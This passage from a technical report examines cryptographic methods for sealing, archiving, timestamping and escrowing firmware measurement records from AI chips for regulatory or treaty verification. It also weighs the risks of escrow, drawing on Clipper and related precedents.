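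Limiting the number of questions per chip may not help much. Operators usually run the same release on all the machines in a hall, so the regulator could ask each of six neighbouring chips about a different release. Li, He and colleagues (2009) argued in *On privacy of property-based remote attestation* that property reports don't protect the configuration by themselves, and described three methods a malicious verifier could use to analyse it. How much protection the reports give depends on how the scheme is built and what the verifier can do.

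The 2006 protocol lets the two sides negotiate the list of bad configurations. For AI chips, it would be sensible to list a release only after someone has documented a flaw in it, and to apply any limit on questions to the whole site. The operator would still lose some privacy with each documented flaw. Once five of the six releases were listed, showing that a chip had been running none of those five would reveal that it had been running the sixth.

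### Firmware that nobody outside may read

All these checks assume that someone the regulator trusts has examined the firmware, either to certify it or to put it on a list. An AI company with custom firmware may refuse to show the source code to anyone. Imamura designed *Attestable Audit* for this case. It replaces the human certifier with two programs that run in secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that can attest to what they run.

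One program, the builder, compiles the private source code and issues a certificate containing a hash of the source and the measurement of the compiled result. The other program, the auditor, tests the same source and issues a certificate containing the source hash and the verdicts. The tests might include fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail), AI code review or checking a formal proof. Both programs are public, so the verifier can compute their measurements and confirm that nobody has altered them.

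The verifier then checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and the same hash of the build settings, and that the measurement in the builder's certificate matches the one the running device reports. If all three match, the device is running software built from code that received those verdicts, and the verifier has seen neither the source nor the compiled program.

However, the verifier sees the measurement. It can tell which chips run the same firmware and when the firmware changes, though it can't reconstruct secret code from a hash. To seal the measurement as well, the operator would have to prove that the value inside C is the one in the builder's certificate. The 2006 protocol does much the same with its own certificates, but nobody appears to have combined the two designs.

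A combined design could also deal with flaws in private firmware, for which the regulator has no list of hashes. The regulator would specify a test for the flaw, and the operator would have the auditor run it on last year's source code. The hashes would show that the firmware in last year's reports was built from this code.

Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A certificate records what one audit found under particular settings, and doesn't rule out that another audit failed. The regulator should therefore prescribe the audits and their settings instead of letting the operator choose them. It should also consider how much each kind of audit can show. A proof checker can establish a theorem, given its stated assumptions, while a clean fuzzing run shows only that nothing failed during that run.

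The certificates also depend on the machine that produces them. Because physical attacks such as TEE.fail are cheap, Imamura recommends that a neutral third party, possibly a cloud company, host the builder and the auditor. Two rival states might struggle to agree on a host.

Imamura has built only a small part of the system. In the prototype, an enclave on an Intel processor checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it with the security tool Bandit, and signs the results together with the script's hash. The prototype does not compile firmware or match a certificate to a running chip.

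## Keeping sealed records complete and trustworthy for years

A firmware flaw may be discovered long after the chips ran it, and by then investigators have only the records that somebody kept. Some signed data has to last 30 years or more, according to *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), a proposed internet standard for proving that data existed at a certain time. AI chips go out of use much sooner, but a dispute about a training run could easily outlast the chips that ran it.

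### What has to survive

An investigator who wants to open one sealed report needs more than the commitment:

| Record | Who could keep it | Cost of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed report containing the commitment | Regulator, with a copy at the operator | No independent evidence of what the chip ran |
| Nonce and time of receipt | Regulator and a timestamping service | No reliable date for the report |
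| Measurement and opening value | Operator | Nobody can open the commitment |
| Certificates and revocation results | Vendor and regulator | Nobody can confirm that a genuine chip signed the report |
| Firmware image | Vendor, or the operator for custom firmware | Investigators know the hash but can't examine the code |

The opening value r is the hardest of these to replace. An operator that has lost the measurement m but still has r can try it with each of the six approved releases to see which one reproduces the commitment. Without r, the operator can't prove which release it committed to, even if its own files name the right one. The value can also be put in escrow so that another party can recover it. Salts take up little space. With one 128-bit salt per report, the 10,000 chips in the data centre example use about 58 megabytes of salts a year, or less than 4 gigabytes with a separate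 salt for each of the 64 measurement records. Backups are therefore easy to keep, although each one is another copy that could leak.

The regulator should save the certificates and the response from the vendor's revocation service on the day each report arrives, because the service may be offline ten years later. It should do this for every report, not just once per chip, because an H100 gets a new attestation key when its early firmware changes. The ERS format has a field for certificates and revocation data, but its timestamps don't protect that field, so an investigator needs another way to check the contents.

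The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) suggests that vendors publish their firmware binaries in an open repository, backed by a log that prevents later tampering. An AI company won't publish custom firmware, but it can keep its own copy of the image. The inspector can measure any copy and compare the result with the opened value, so it doesn't matter who stored the copy.

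### Keylime's stored attestations

Keylime, an open-source program that attests servers with TPMs, normally keeps no history. It checks each signed TPM report against a policy, then overwrites the record. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes an extension that keeps the reports so that an auditor can repeat the check later. Red Hat was still building the extension at the time and planned to offer it as an experimental option.

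The extension also keeps every version of the policy, and a record of which signing key belonged to which TPM. Signatures on both go into Rekor, a tamper-resistant public log, so that even the people who wrote a policy can't alter it afterwards. The auditor then works through the archive in this order:

1. Check the policy and the key record against the log.
2. Check the signature on the TPM report, along with its nonce and its timer reading.
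3. Use the report to authenticate the rest of the stored data, such as the list of software the machine loaded.
4. Compare everything with the policy and reach a verdict.

None of this requires access to the machine, which may no longer exist. The auditor can also substitute a different policy. If someone discovers a vulnerability today, the archive can show when each machine was first and last exposed to it, and how long the operator took to install the fix. The regulator in the data centre example needs this information.

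Keylime's archive contains exact measurements, however, and Red Hat calls such records extremely sensitive. If the measurements were sealed, the regulator could still check signatures and nonces as reports arrive, but comparing the measurements with a corrected list would require the operator to open them or provide a zero-knowledge proof.

Red Hat argues that nobody has to trust the party storing the reports, because the TPM has signed them. Changing a report invalidates its signature, and replacing it with a copy of an earlier one repeats a nonce and puts the timer readings out of order. These checks don't detect a deleted report, because the remaining nonces are still unique and the timer readings still increase.

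### Missing and misdated reports

A nonce, a random number that the regulator sends to the chip, sets the earliest time the chip could have signed a report containing it. The time of receipt sets the latest. If the regulator sends a nonce at 09:00 and receives the report by 09:02, the chip must have signed it in those two minutes. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) uses a nonce in a scheme that would let North Korea commit to a full list of its nuclear sites and reveal them one by one. Each commitment includes a random number from an outside party, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after that party generated the number.

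The operator has to trust the regulator about when each report arrived. A signed receipt for each report or an independent timestamping service would fix that.

To expose deletions, the chip could number its reports, so that a jump from 211 to 213 means one is missing. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stronger method for repeated declarations, in which each signature also covers a hash of the previous signed commitment. For chip report number n, the signed message would be:

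N_n, claim_n, C_n, H(report_(n−1))

Nobody can then remove or replace report 212 without breaking the link from report 213, and only the chip can sign a new 213. But if the last ten reports disappear, the rest still form a valid chain, so someone other than the archive's keeper has to hold a recent copy of the latest hash.

The chip would have to keep the previous hash when the power goes off. If it can't, the regulator can compute each nonce from a new random number and a hash of the chip's last report. The chip signs the nonce as usual, and the reports form a chain without any change to the hardware.

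Since the regulator receives every report within minutes, the operator has little chance to tamper with the archive. The chain matters more to an arbiter who doesn't fully trust the regulator, or to two states that don't trust each other.

A shared log serves the same purpose for a whole site. Each evening, the log's operator could combine the day's 10,000 reports into a hash tree, add the previous day's root and publish the new root. To prove that one report was in the tree, the operator would supply about 14 helper hashes, or 448 bytes with SHA-256. ERS uses hash trees similarly, with one timestamp on the root covering the whole group. The regulator can delete a report once its retention period ends without affecting the proof for any other report.

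### When a log has two versions

A log's operator can still cheat by keeping two versions. Suppose the report from chip 4,017 on 3 March would embarrass the data centre's owner. The operator builds one hash tree with the report and another without it, then gives the first tree's root to the regulator, who finds the report, and the second tree's root to the arbiter. Both trees pass every check, because a hash tree only proves that an entry belongs to a particular root.

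The regulator and the arbiter would discover this by comparing roots. If the log operator has to sign each root, two different signed roots for 3 March are proof of cheating that they can show to anyone. The operator also can't merge the two versions later, because every later root depends on the earlier ones. To avoid being caught, it would have to prevent the regulator and the arbiter from ever comparing roots.

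Several independent witnesses make this harder. Each witness signs a root only after checking that the new log extends the version it signed before, and readers reject any root without enough of these signatures. For a treaty, each state could appoint a witness. Printing the daily root in a newspaper would also work if people look at it.

### Periods with no report

Even a perfect archive of daily reports doesn't show what firmware the chips ran between reports. If the regulator asks every chip for a report at 09:00, the operator can restart the chips with different firmware at 09:05 and restore the approved release before the next morning. Opening both reports would not reveal the change.

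Hourly reports shorten the gap, but a startup counter can close it. The root of trust would add one to the counter whenever the chip loads firmware, and include the count in each signed report. Three cases can arise between Monday's report and Tuesday's:

| Monday | Tuesday | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 41 | The chip ran the same firmware throughout |
| 41 | 42 | The chip restarted once, and the two reports cover both sessions |
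| 41 | 43 | The chip restarted twice, and session 42 has no report |

TPM 2.0 chips already include a count of resets in their signed reports. On a GPU, a reset counter would have to keep its value through a power cut and go up even when the driver reloads firmware without a full restart. The counter can't detect an attack that changes running code after the chip has measured it.

To cover session 42 as well, the chip could keep a running hash in permanent memory and update it at every startup, using the same rule as TPM registers. The next report would seal the running hash together with the current measurement. In a dispute, the operator would have to produce a sequence of measurements that leads to that hash, including the one from session 42.

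As Ounsworth and colleagues warned, an open counter can help an attacker. It also reveals restarts, which often indicate an update. An operator might therefore prefer to seal the count, but then the regulator would learn about a missing session only when the count was opened.

For chips without a counter, the regulator can send its nonces at unpredictable times. Suppose the operator runs forbidden firmware for six hours a night, and the regulator contacts each chip once a day at a random time. One chip has a 75 per cent chance of going undetected on any given night, and about a 6 per cent chance of going undetected for ten nights in a row. With 100 chips, the chance that all of them go undetected for even one night is practically zero. The deadline for answering has to be shorter than the time a restart takes, or the operator could switch back to approved firmware before replying.

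Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a network fault. An oversight agreement could require notice of planned outages and a report as soon as the chip is back online. The chip's counter would then show whether it had started up during the outage. If a chip never comes back online, an inspector might have to look for it.

### When the cryptography fails

The cryptography in an old report can stop working while the files are still intact. The effect depends on which part fails:

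| Failure | Salted hash | Pedersen commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | An attacker must find a second input for an existing hash | One discrete logarithm lets the operator open every old report falsely |
| Hiding | An attack that recovers inputs would reveal old measurements | Cannot fail if the operator has revealed nothing else about r |

Hash functions usually fail when researchers find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. Philippe and colleagues cite SHA-1, for which researchers produced two PDF documents with the same hash years after cryptographers began to expect a collision. For a 256-bit hash, brute force needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find some collision, but about 2²⁵⁶ to find a second input that matches an existing hash. An operator who wants to change an old sealed report faces the harder task, so a collision attack discovered in 2035 would not by itself let it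 replace the contents of a report sealed in 2027.

New reports would be at risk straight away if the operator supplies the random number r, although having the operator supply it is otherwise a good defence against secret messages from the chip. Before the chip commits, the operator could look for two values of r that give the same hash with two different releases. If the chip draws r itself, the operator can't prepare such a pair.

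Pedersen commitments fail more abruptly, because the false opening from the small example would then work on the entire archive. The operator can protect the archive before that happens by making a second commitment with a hash function:

C₂ = H(C, m, r, s)

Here s is a new random number. The regulator timestamps C₂ while discrete logarithms are still hard, and any later opening has to fit both C and C₂. The operator knows only the true opening of C then, so it can't put a false one into C₂. If it puts in a value that doesn't open C, the later opening will fail, and the arbiter can treat that as a refusal.

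*ELSA* (2018), a design for storing large datasets securely over long periods, uses commitments with a stronger form of binding so that users can renew them. Roughly, anyone who makes such a commitment must already know the message they will later reveal. A Pedersen commitment renewed with a hash no longer hides the measurement unconditionally.

Hiding the measurements probably matters less as the years pass. A scrapped chip's firmware version is of little use to a thief, although custom settings could still interest a rival. An operator can also delete r when the retention period ends, though an archived salted hash would still be open to attack. For a long archive of ordinary firmware reports, the salted hash looks safer, because false openings would do more damage than exposing old secrets.

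Both constructions are equally vulnerable if the signature scheme fails. Anyone who could work out a chip's signing key from its public key could sign new reports for any past date. The operator might forge a clean report, or a regulator might forge one that the operator can't open, then accuse the operator of withholding the opening value.

A timestamp from before the failure separates genuine reports from later forgeries. But timestamps usually rely on signatures too, so Gondrom and colleagues have the archive renew its timestamps. Suppose a service timestamps a report in 2027 with signature scheme A, and in 2031 another service timestamps the first timestamp with scheme B. If scheme A fails in 2034, a forger can forge everything from 2027 but not the 2031 timestamp.

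This renewal doesn't require rereading the reports. But if the tree's hash function is weakening, the archive must hash all the original reports again with a new function, together with their old timestamps. It couldn't do this if it had kept only the daily roots. According to Keyfactor, the cryptographic library Bouncy Castle supports both kinds of renewal.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

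In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

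Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency and two other agencies had confirmed in a statement that the discoveries affect some cryptography now in use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Neither statement names an algorithm, so a chip designer can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any part of a sealed report.

The companies did rule out the post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some confusion arose because Anthropic had published separate research days before on lattices, the mathematics behind two of those standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning to that research, but Anthropic and OpenAI state that the new weaknesses are unrelated to it.

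The quantum attack described in the lattice research is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing to move to post-quantum cryptography, using the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

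### Replacing old cryptography

Hash functions can also be combined. The simplest way is to publish two hashes of the same message side by side, so a false opening has to match both. But the measurement leaks if either function stops hiding it. Philippe and colleagues recommend special combinations that keep each required property as long as one of the functions has it. Each side in a treaty could then choose a function it trusts.

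A chip could also sign two commitments to the same measurement, a salted hash and a Pedersen commitment, each made with its own random number. The operator would use the Pedersen commitment for zero-knowledge proofs, and an opening would have to match both commitments.

Post-quantum signatures take up more space than older ones. A signature is 384 bytes with RSA-3072, an older scheme, and 2,420 bytes with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a lattice-based standard, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST. In the example, where chips sign daily reports that total 3.65 million a year, the switch would increase signature storage from 1.4 to 8.8 gigabytes a year, which is still trivial. If the chips signed a report every minute, the post-quantum signatures would take up nearly 13 terabytes a year, so a startup counter is a better way to close the gaps.

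New signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature that no production system uses. SLH-DSA is a more conservative option, a standard signature whose security depends only on hash functions. If the commitments are salted hashes, the security of the whole archive could then depend only on hash functions. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page lists an April 2026 draft that adds versions of SLH-DSA for devices that sign a limited number of times. These could suit a chip that reports once a day, since it signs only about 3,650 reports in ten years.

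Replacing signatures in the chips will be slow. Earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). A US executive order requires the most sensitive federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, and NIST plans to remove the vulnerable algorithms from its standards by 2035. A firmware update might give a GPU a new way to sign reports, but it can't change the startup code the manufacturer fixed in the chip.

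The regulator can protect its archive without waiting for new chips by timestamping every old report now with a post-quantum signature, and each new one on arrival. Reports from existing chips would then remain good evidence even if someone later broke their signatures. Once an attacker can forge a chip's signature within the time allowed for a reply, timestamps no longer protect new reports, and the regulator would need chips that sign with a different scheme.

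## Who holds the means of opening

A commitment lets the regulator check a disclosed measurement but can't force anyone to disclose it. If the data centre's operator deletes the opening value r, or keeps it and refuses to hand it over, the regulator is left with 3.65 million signed reports a year that it can't open. Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, note the same limit for encrypted messages, where cryptography can't guarantee that a user will cooperate, though the law may compel them to.

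An oversight agreement can leave r with the operator and penalise refusal to disclose it, or it can set up an escrow so that someone else can recover the value.

### The operator keeps the opening value

In the simplest arrangement, the operator stores m and r for every report and sends them to the inspector when the arbiter orders an opening. False values fail the check, so the operator can only send the true ones or refuse.

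An operator will be tempted to refuse to open a record whenever the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for what the record would show. Suppose the fine is $50 million for running a flawed release and $5 million for withholding a record. An operator that ran the flawed release saves $45 million by claiming to have lost its files. The agreement therefore has to penalize a failure to open a record at least as severely as the worst thing the record could have shown.

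That is hard on an operator whose disk fails. If it loses one opening value in 10,000, it can't open 365 of the year's reports. The agreement could allow that many losses, but a dishonest operator could then choose which 365 reports to keep sealed.

Regular tests would help. Each month the regulator could pick 300 old reports at random, and the operator would prove in zero knowledge that it can open each one. If 1 per cent of the values were missing, the test would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. The operator could still delete everything after a test, but it would have trouble explaining why files that had just passed were missing a month later.

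Theft of the opening values is a small concern. The operator's own inventory already lists the firmware on its machines, so a thief who broke in would learn little more from the values.

### The chip regenerates it

If the chip can recompute r, deleting files doesn't help the operator. The root of trust could again derive each opening value from a secret seed and a counter, but here it would generate the seed, K, at its first startup and never release it. For report number n, the opening value would be

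r_n = H(K, n)

In a dispute, the arbiter would sign an order naming the chip and the report numbers. The chip would check the signature, recompute the values and encrypt them for the inspector. If the firmware was on the approved list, the chip wouldn't need to store its old measurements, since r_n is enough to identify the release. For custom firmware or settings, the chip could encrypt m with another key derived from K and attach the result to each report.

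The computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed a similar scheme for phones, called self-escrow, which Monteiro (2026) describes in *Security Is Not Enough*. The phone holds its own recovery key. Police can use it only if they have the phone, wait a set time, and get the manufacturer's cooperation. The phone also displays a notice when it starts up. These features make mass surveillance and secret access harder.

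Inspectors of a data centre would need possession of the chips because the operator controls the network and could withhold the order. But holding 10,000 chips for a 72-hour waiting period would take 720,000 chip-hours of computing out of use.

The main weakness is that the evidence is lost if the chip is destroyed. Chips fail and operators scrap them, and an operator that feared an opening could destroy a chip and report that it had failed. Tamper protection might make this easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that would make a chip self-destruct if someone tried to extract its private key. The enclosure would protect K from thieves, but it would also let the operator erase the chip's records by drilling into the case.

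A firmware update could accidentally have the same effect if it changed K, as updates change the H100's attestation key. So K would have to stay the same across updates.

Anyone who extracted K could open every sealed report the chip had made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls it unclear how well the H100 protects the private key it already has. The chip's designer might also be able to expose K. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a designer in a rival state might interfere with how the chip generates its keys, or abuse its authority to sign firmware updates. Such a designer could keep a copy of K when the chip is made, or sign an update that reveals it.

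### The chip encrypts it to an arbiter

A report can carry its own opening, encrypted so that only the arbiter can read it. The regulator then has everything it needs in its archive, apart from the arbiter's key. The encrypted disclosures in the SD-CWT format work this way, but the regulator can't check them. Camenisch and Shoup solved this with verifiable encryption, in which the sender proves that the ciphertext contains the right message. Applied to a Pedersen commitment, it would work like this:

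1. The arbiter publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching private key.
2. The sender encrypts m and r with the published key and attaches a label, such as "chip 4,017, 3 March, expires in ten years".
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the ciphertext contains an opening of C.
4. The regulator checks the proof when the report arrives, rejects the report if the proof fails, and otherwise stores the ciphertext.
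5. In a dispute, the arbiter decrypts the ciphertext and proves that it did so correctly.

The proof in step 3 resembles the one that links a commitment to a certificate, with the ciphertext in place of the certificate. Earlier methods needed many test encryptions, and the verifier had to keep the whole exchange. With the method of Camenisch and Shoup, the verifier keeps only a short ciphertext. With a 3,072-bit modulus, each ciphertext would take up about 3 kilobytes, or about 11 gigabytes for a year's reports in the example.

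The label prevents the regulator from changing the terms. If the regulator altered the expiry date and sent the ciphertext to the arbiter, the decryption would reveal nothing about the original message. A dishonest arbiter can still decrypt under the original label at any time.

An honest arbiter doesn't have to reveal the measurement. After decrypting r, it can itself run the revocation check for a flawed release, then announce and prove the result. The regulator gets the same yes-or-no answer without the operator's help.

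Either the chip or its host computer could be the sender. If the chip's root of trust encrypts the opening and signs the ciphertext along with the rest of the report, the proof is largely redundant, because the regulator already relies on the root of trust to measure the firmware. The commitment could then be a salted hash. If the host encrypts the opening, the regulator needs the proof.

The operator now gains little by refusing to open the commitment, but the arbiter becomes powerful. Camenisch and Shoup admit that proofs of correct decryption don't prevent a trusted party from giving secrets to someone unauthorised. Bruschi and colleagues warn that escrow in general lets the key's holder decrypt anything at any time without leaving a trace.

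One proposal uses ciphertexts that become readable only after the authority makes a public request. Witness encryption would be the ideal tool for this, but it is not yet practical. Substitutes rely on committees whose members could secretly decrypt the data together.

The ciphertexts also must stay secure for as long as the archive exists. The security of the Camenisch and Shoup scheme depends on a problem related to factoring large numbers, so a large quantum computer could decrypt every ciphertext. A Pedersen commitment stored next to such a ciphertext is therefore no longer unconditionally hiding. Changing the key every few months would at least limit how much a single stolen key could open.

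### A precedent in group signatures

Cryptographers have long used the same structure to identify anonymous signers. In a group signature scheme, any member can sign for the group, and outsiders can't tell which member signed. If a signature leads to a dispute, a named authority can identify the signer. *Verifiable Encryption and Applications to Group Signatures and Signature Sharing* (Camenisch and Damgård, 1998) shows how to build such schemes from ordinary signature and encryption methods.

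In the version Camenisch and Shoup outline, the signer commits to its identifying information and encrypts the opening to the authority. It then proves that the committed information is correct and that the ciphertext contains the opening. A signature is invalid without this proof, so signers can't leave out the means of identifying them. The authority must also prove that it decrypted correctly, which stops it from framing an innocent member. IBM used the encryption scheme in idemix, a prototype system for anonymous credentials.

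Unlike with a group signature, the regulator knows which chip signed a sealed report but not what it was running. The rule about invalid signatures still applies, so the regulator would treat a report without a valid ciphertext as no report at all. But opening one chip's report may reveal the firmware of every chip in the hall, whereas identifying one signer exposes only that member of the group.

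### Several bodies hold shares

A single arbiter can lose its key, misuse it or have it stolen. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret among n holders so that any k of them can recover it, while k − 1 of them together learn nothing about it. The secret is one point on a random curve, and each holder gets a different point. When k = 3, the curve is a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

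Take the opening value from the small Pedersen example, r = 4, and again keep only remainders after division by 11. To share it among five bodies, the chip chooses two random numbers as the other coefficients. Suppose both happen to be 1:

q(x) = 4 + x + x² mod 11

Each body receives the value of q at its own number:

| Body | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 | 10 |
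| 3 | 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 + 5 + 25 = 34 | 1 |

The secret is q(0). For bodies 1, 3 and 4, the standard formula for fitting a curve through three points reduces to

r = 2 × (share 1) − 2 × (share 3) + (share 4)

which gives 12 − 10 + 2 = 4. If bodies 1 and 3 try without a third, they know only that r is 2 plus share 4. That share could be anything from 0 to 10, so r could be too, and their two shares have told them nothing.

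If two bodies lose their shares, the others can still recover the secret, and a thief who steals two shares learns nothing about it. Shamir recommended this ratio, n = 2k − 1, for that reason. The holders can also replace their shares by choosing a new curve with the same secret, so that a thief can't combine a share stolen this year with two stolen next year.

The five bodies could share the arbiter's private key instead of splitting 3.65 million opening values one at a time, which nobody would do in practice. Three of them would then have to cooperate to decrypt each ciphertext. Camenisch and Shoup note that their scheme supports this. If a chip instead split its seed K among the bodies, they would need proof that their shares were consistent. Publicly verifiable secret sharing provides this proof. The chip encrypts each share to its holder, publishes commitments to the shares and the curve,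 and proves that they match.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that control over a chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. The same range of parties could control openings. For example, opening a report might require three of five shares, with two rival states holding two each and a neutral body holding the fifth. Neither rival could open a report or block an opening alone, so the neutral body would decide if they disagreed. Both states would need to expect that body to stay neutral for years.

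A badly chosen threshold can be worse than a single key. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research ran an online election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to annul the vote, as Schneier on Security reported in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association then switched to requiring only two of the three trustees.

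According to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, any five of seven keyholders can reconstruct the root key of DNSSEC after a disaster. DNSSEC authenticates internet domain names, and its root key can be recovered this way even if two keyholders are unavailable.

Even with sharing, three of the five bodies can block an opening by withholding their shares. Sharing also offers little protection if three of them answer to the same government.

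### Opening is slow or expensive

Dividing the key doesn't limit what the holders can do once enough of them agree. Bellare and Goldwasser (1996), in *Encapsulated Key Escrow*, worried that a trustworthy government might be replaced by an untrustworthy one, which could then recover everyone's keys at once. They proposed putting each secret in a "time capsule" that takes a set amount of computing to open. An authority would have enough computing power to open a few capsules, but not millions.

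A simple capsule encrypts the secret with a key short enough to find by trying every possibility, and the key's length sets the amount of work. The authority could finish the search sooner by splitting it among more machines. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's puzzle, based on repeated squaring, seems to resist this speedup because each step needs the result of the previous one.

The authority has to know that the capsule contains the right secret and that opening it won't take a thousand years. Bellare and Goldwasser let it check both without opening the capsule. Adapted to a sealed measurement, the method would go as follows:

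1. The sender splits m and r into two random halves, so that m = m₀ + m₁ and r = r₀ + r₁, and publishes a Pedersen commitment to each half. The two commitments multiply to C.
2. It puts the second half, m₁ and r₁, in a capsule.
3. It repeats this 20 times with new random halves.
4. The authority picks some of the 20 at random. For these, the sender reveals the second half and the capsule's key, and the authority checks the contents and the key's length.
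5. For the others, the sender reveals only the first half, and the authority checks it against its commitment.

The authority does not see both halves of any pair until it needs to recover m and r. It then breaks open one of the remaining capsules and adds the half inside to the half it already has. A sender could make all the remaining capsules bad only by guessing the authority's selection exactly, and the chance of that is about one in a million.

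The delay has to start when the authority decides to open a record. In some earlier schemes, the authority received part of the key from its trustees and had to search for the rest. Bellare and Goldwasser showed that the authority could do this search in advance and recover the key as soon as the trustees handed over their part. They fixed this by dividing the capsule itself among the trustees, so that nobody could start work on opening it until enough trustees had combined their shares.

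The scheme is designed to prevent mass opening, but this protection may be too strong for the data centre dispute, where the regulator has a legitimate reason to open many capsules. If one machine takes a day to open a capsule, a regulator with 20 suspicious reports needs 20 machine-days. Checking three months of daily reports from all 10,000 chips would mean opening 900,000 capsules, which would take about 2,500 machine-years.

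The regulator could open a random sample of capsules, or each capsule could cover more. If a single seed generated all the opening values for one hall and one month, one capsule would be enough to open them all. The agreement would then set the resources the regulator must spend on each hall it is allowed to investigate.

Charles Wright and Mayank Varia express the price in money. Slides published by USENIX give the cost of opening n messages as

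cost = I + M × n

where I is a fixed cost of entry and M is the cost per message. According to Monteiro, they suggest an entry cost of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, which only states could pay, and between $1,000 and $1 million per message. Even at $1,000 each, opening the 900,000 reports would cost $900 million on top of the entry cost.

Wright and Varia apply the idea to records of network traffic in *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*. Such records resemble firmware records more than private messages do. The company that keeps the records chooses how difficult they are to open, so that legitimate investigations are possible but mass surveillance is not.

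If a price is the only barrier to opening a capsule, anyone who can pay it can read the record, whether or not they have a right to. The price also falls as computers improve. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a capsule made today will cost 1/32 as much to open in ten years.

### The case against escrow

Escrow has a long and mostly unsuccessful history in communications. According to the National Academies, the US government feared that an encrypted telephone from AT&T would end wiretapping, and the National Security Agency designed the Clipper chip in response. Clipper attached an access field to each call containing the call's key, encrypted with a key unique to the chip. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's key. Investigators with a proper legal request could obtain both halves and listen in.

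A researcher soon found that users could fake Clipper's access field, so that their calls were encrypted but the government couldn't recover the key. Verifiable encryption addresses this kind of cheating. But Monteiro attributes Clipper's defeat mainly to commercial objections. One objection was that special chips would slow innovation. American companies also expected foreign customers to reject a product that gave the US government access to their data.

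Abelson, Anderson and colleagues made the best-known technical case against such systems in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), when US and British leaders were calling for access to encrypted messages and phones. Many of these researchers had studied escrow in 1997 and found major flaws in every openly proposed scheme.

Abelson and colleagues argue that escrow keys become a central target. Security engineers would normally insist that such valuable keys be kept offline or held by separate parties, but police want access too quickly for that. The paper cites the 2011 theft from the security company RSA of seed values for its customers' login tokens. A vendor that kept a list of chip seeds would be a similar target.

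Wiretapping access has also been misused. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-access feature in a Vodafone switch to wiretap 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people. Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, adds the more recent Salt Typhoon attack, which exploited phone companies' systems for legal wiretaps.

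Complexity makes mistakes more likely. When the NSA tested telephone switches with mandatory wiretap features, it found security problems in every one. Newer designs have had flaws too. When the cryptographer Eran Tromer saw software developer Ray Ozzie's self-escrow scheme for phones, he immediately noticed that an attacker could trick the police into unlocking somebody else's phone.

### How much applies to firmware records

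A firmware hash is much less sensitive than a private conversation. It contains nothing about the customer's data or the model on the chip, and it becomes less useful to an attacker once the operator installs a patch. But an attacker could learn from a single opened report which known flaws to try on thousands of identical chips, whereas a stolen message exposes only the people in one conversation.

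The newest records are therefore the most dangerous to leak. A delay would protect them well, since a month would give the operator time to update its chips before anyone could read what those chips had been running.

The objection about central targets is weaker here because nobody needs an answer within hours. A dispute over last year's firmware can wait a few weeks, so the arbiter can keep its key offline and split it among several bodies in different places. Disputes should also be rare, so an arbiter for AI chips might use its key a few times a year. Critics of phone escrow point out that staff would use an unlocking key many times a day, and that every use risks error or theft.

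Abelson and colleagues also worry that whoever obtains an escrowed message key can forge messages as well as read them. Someone who obtains an opening value can't use it to produce a false opening. They also can't use it to forge the chip's reports, which the chip signs with a different key, as long as that signing key stays out of escrow.

Their complexity argument concerned hundreds of thousands of software developers and thousands of police agencies. Few companies make AI chips, and an oversight agreement might name a single arbiter. But an escrow function still adds code to the root of trust, and a bug there could undermine every report the chip makes. Leaving r with the operator avoids this risk.

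The rule on refusal is also simpler, because a data centre operator has to send valid reports or explain why it hasn't, whereas criminals could always avoid Clipper by using other encryption. Less privacy is at stake too. Monteiro objects that phone escrow would impose an access system on everyone, including people under no suspicion. Sealed measurements would apply to a limited number of companies, which other laws already require to keep records for inspection.

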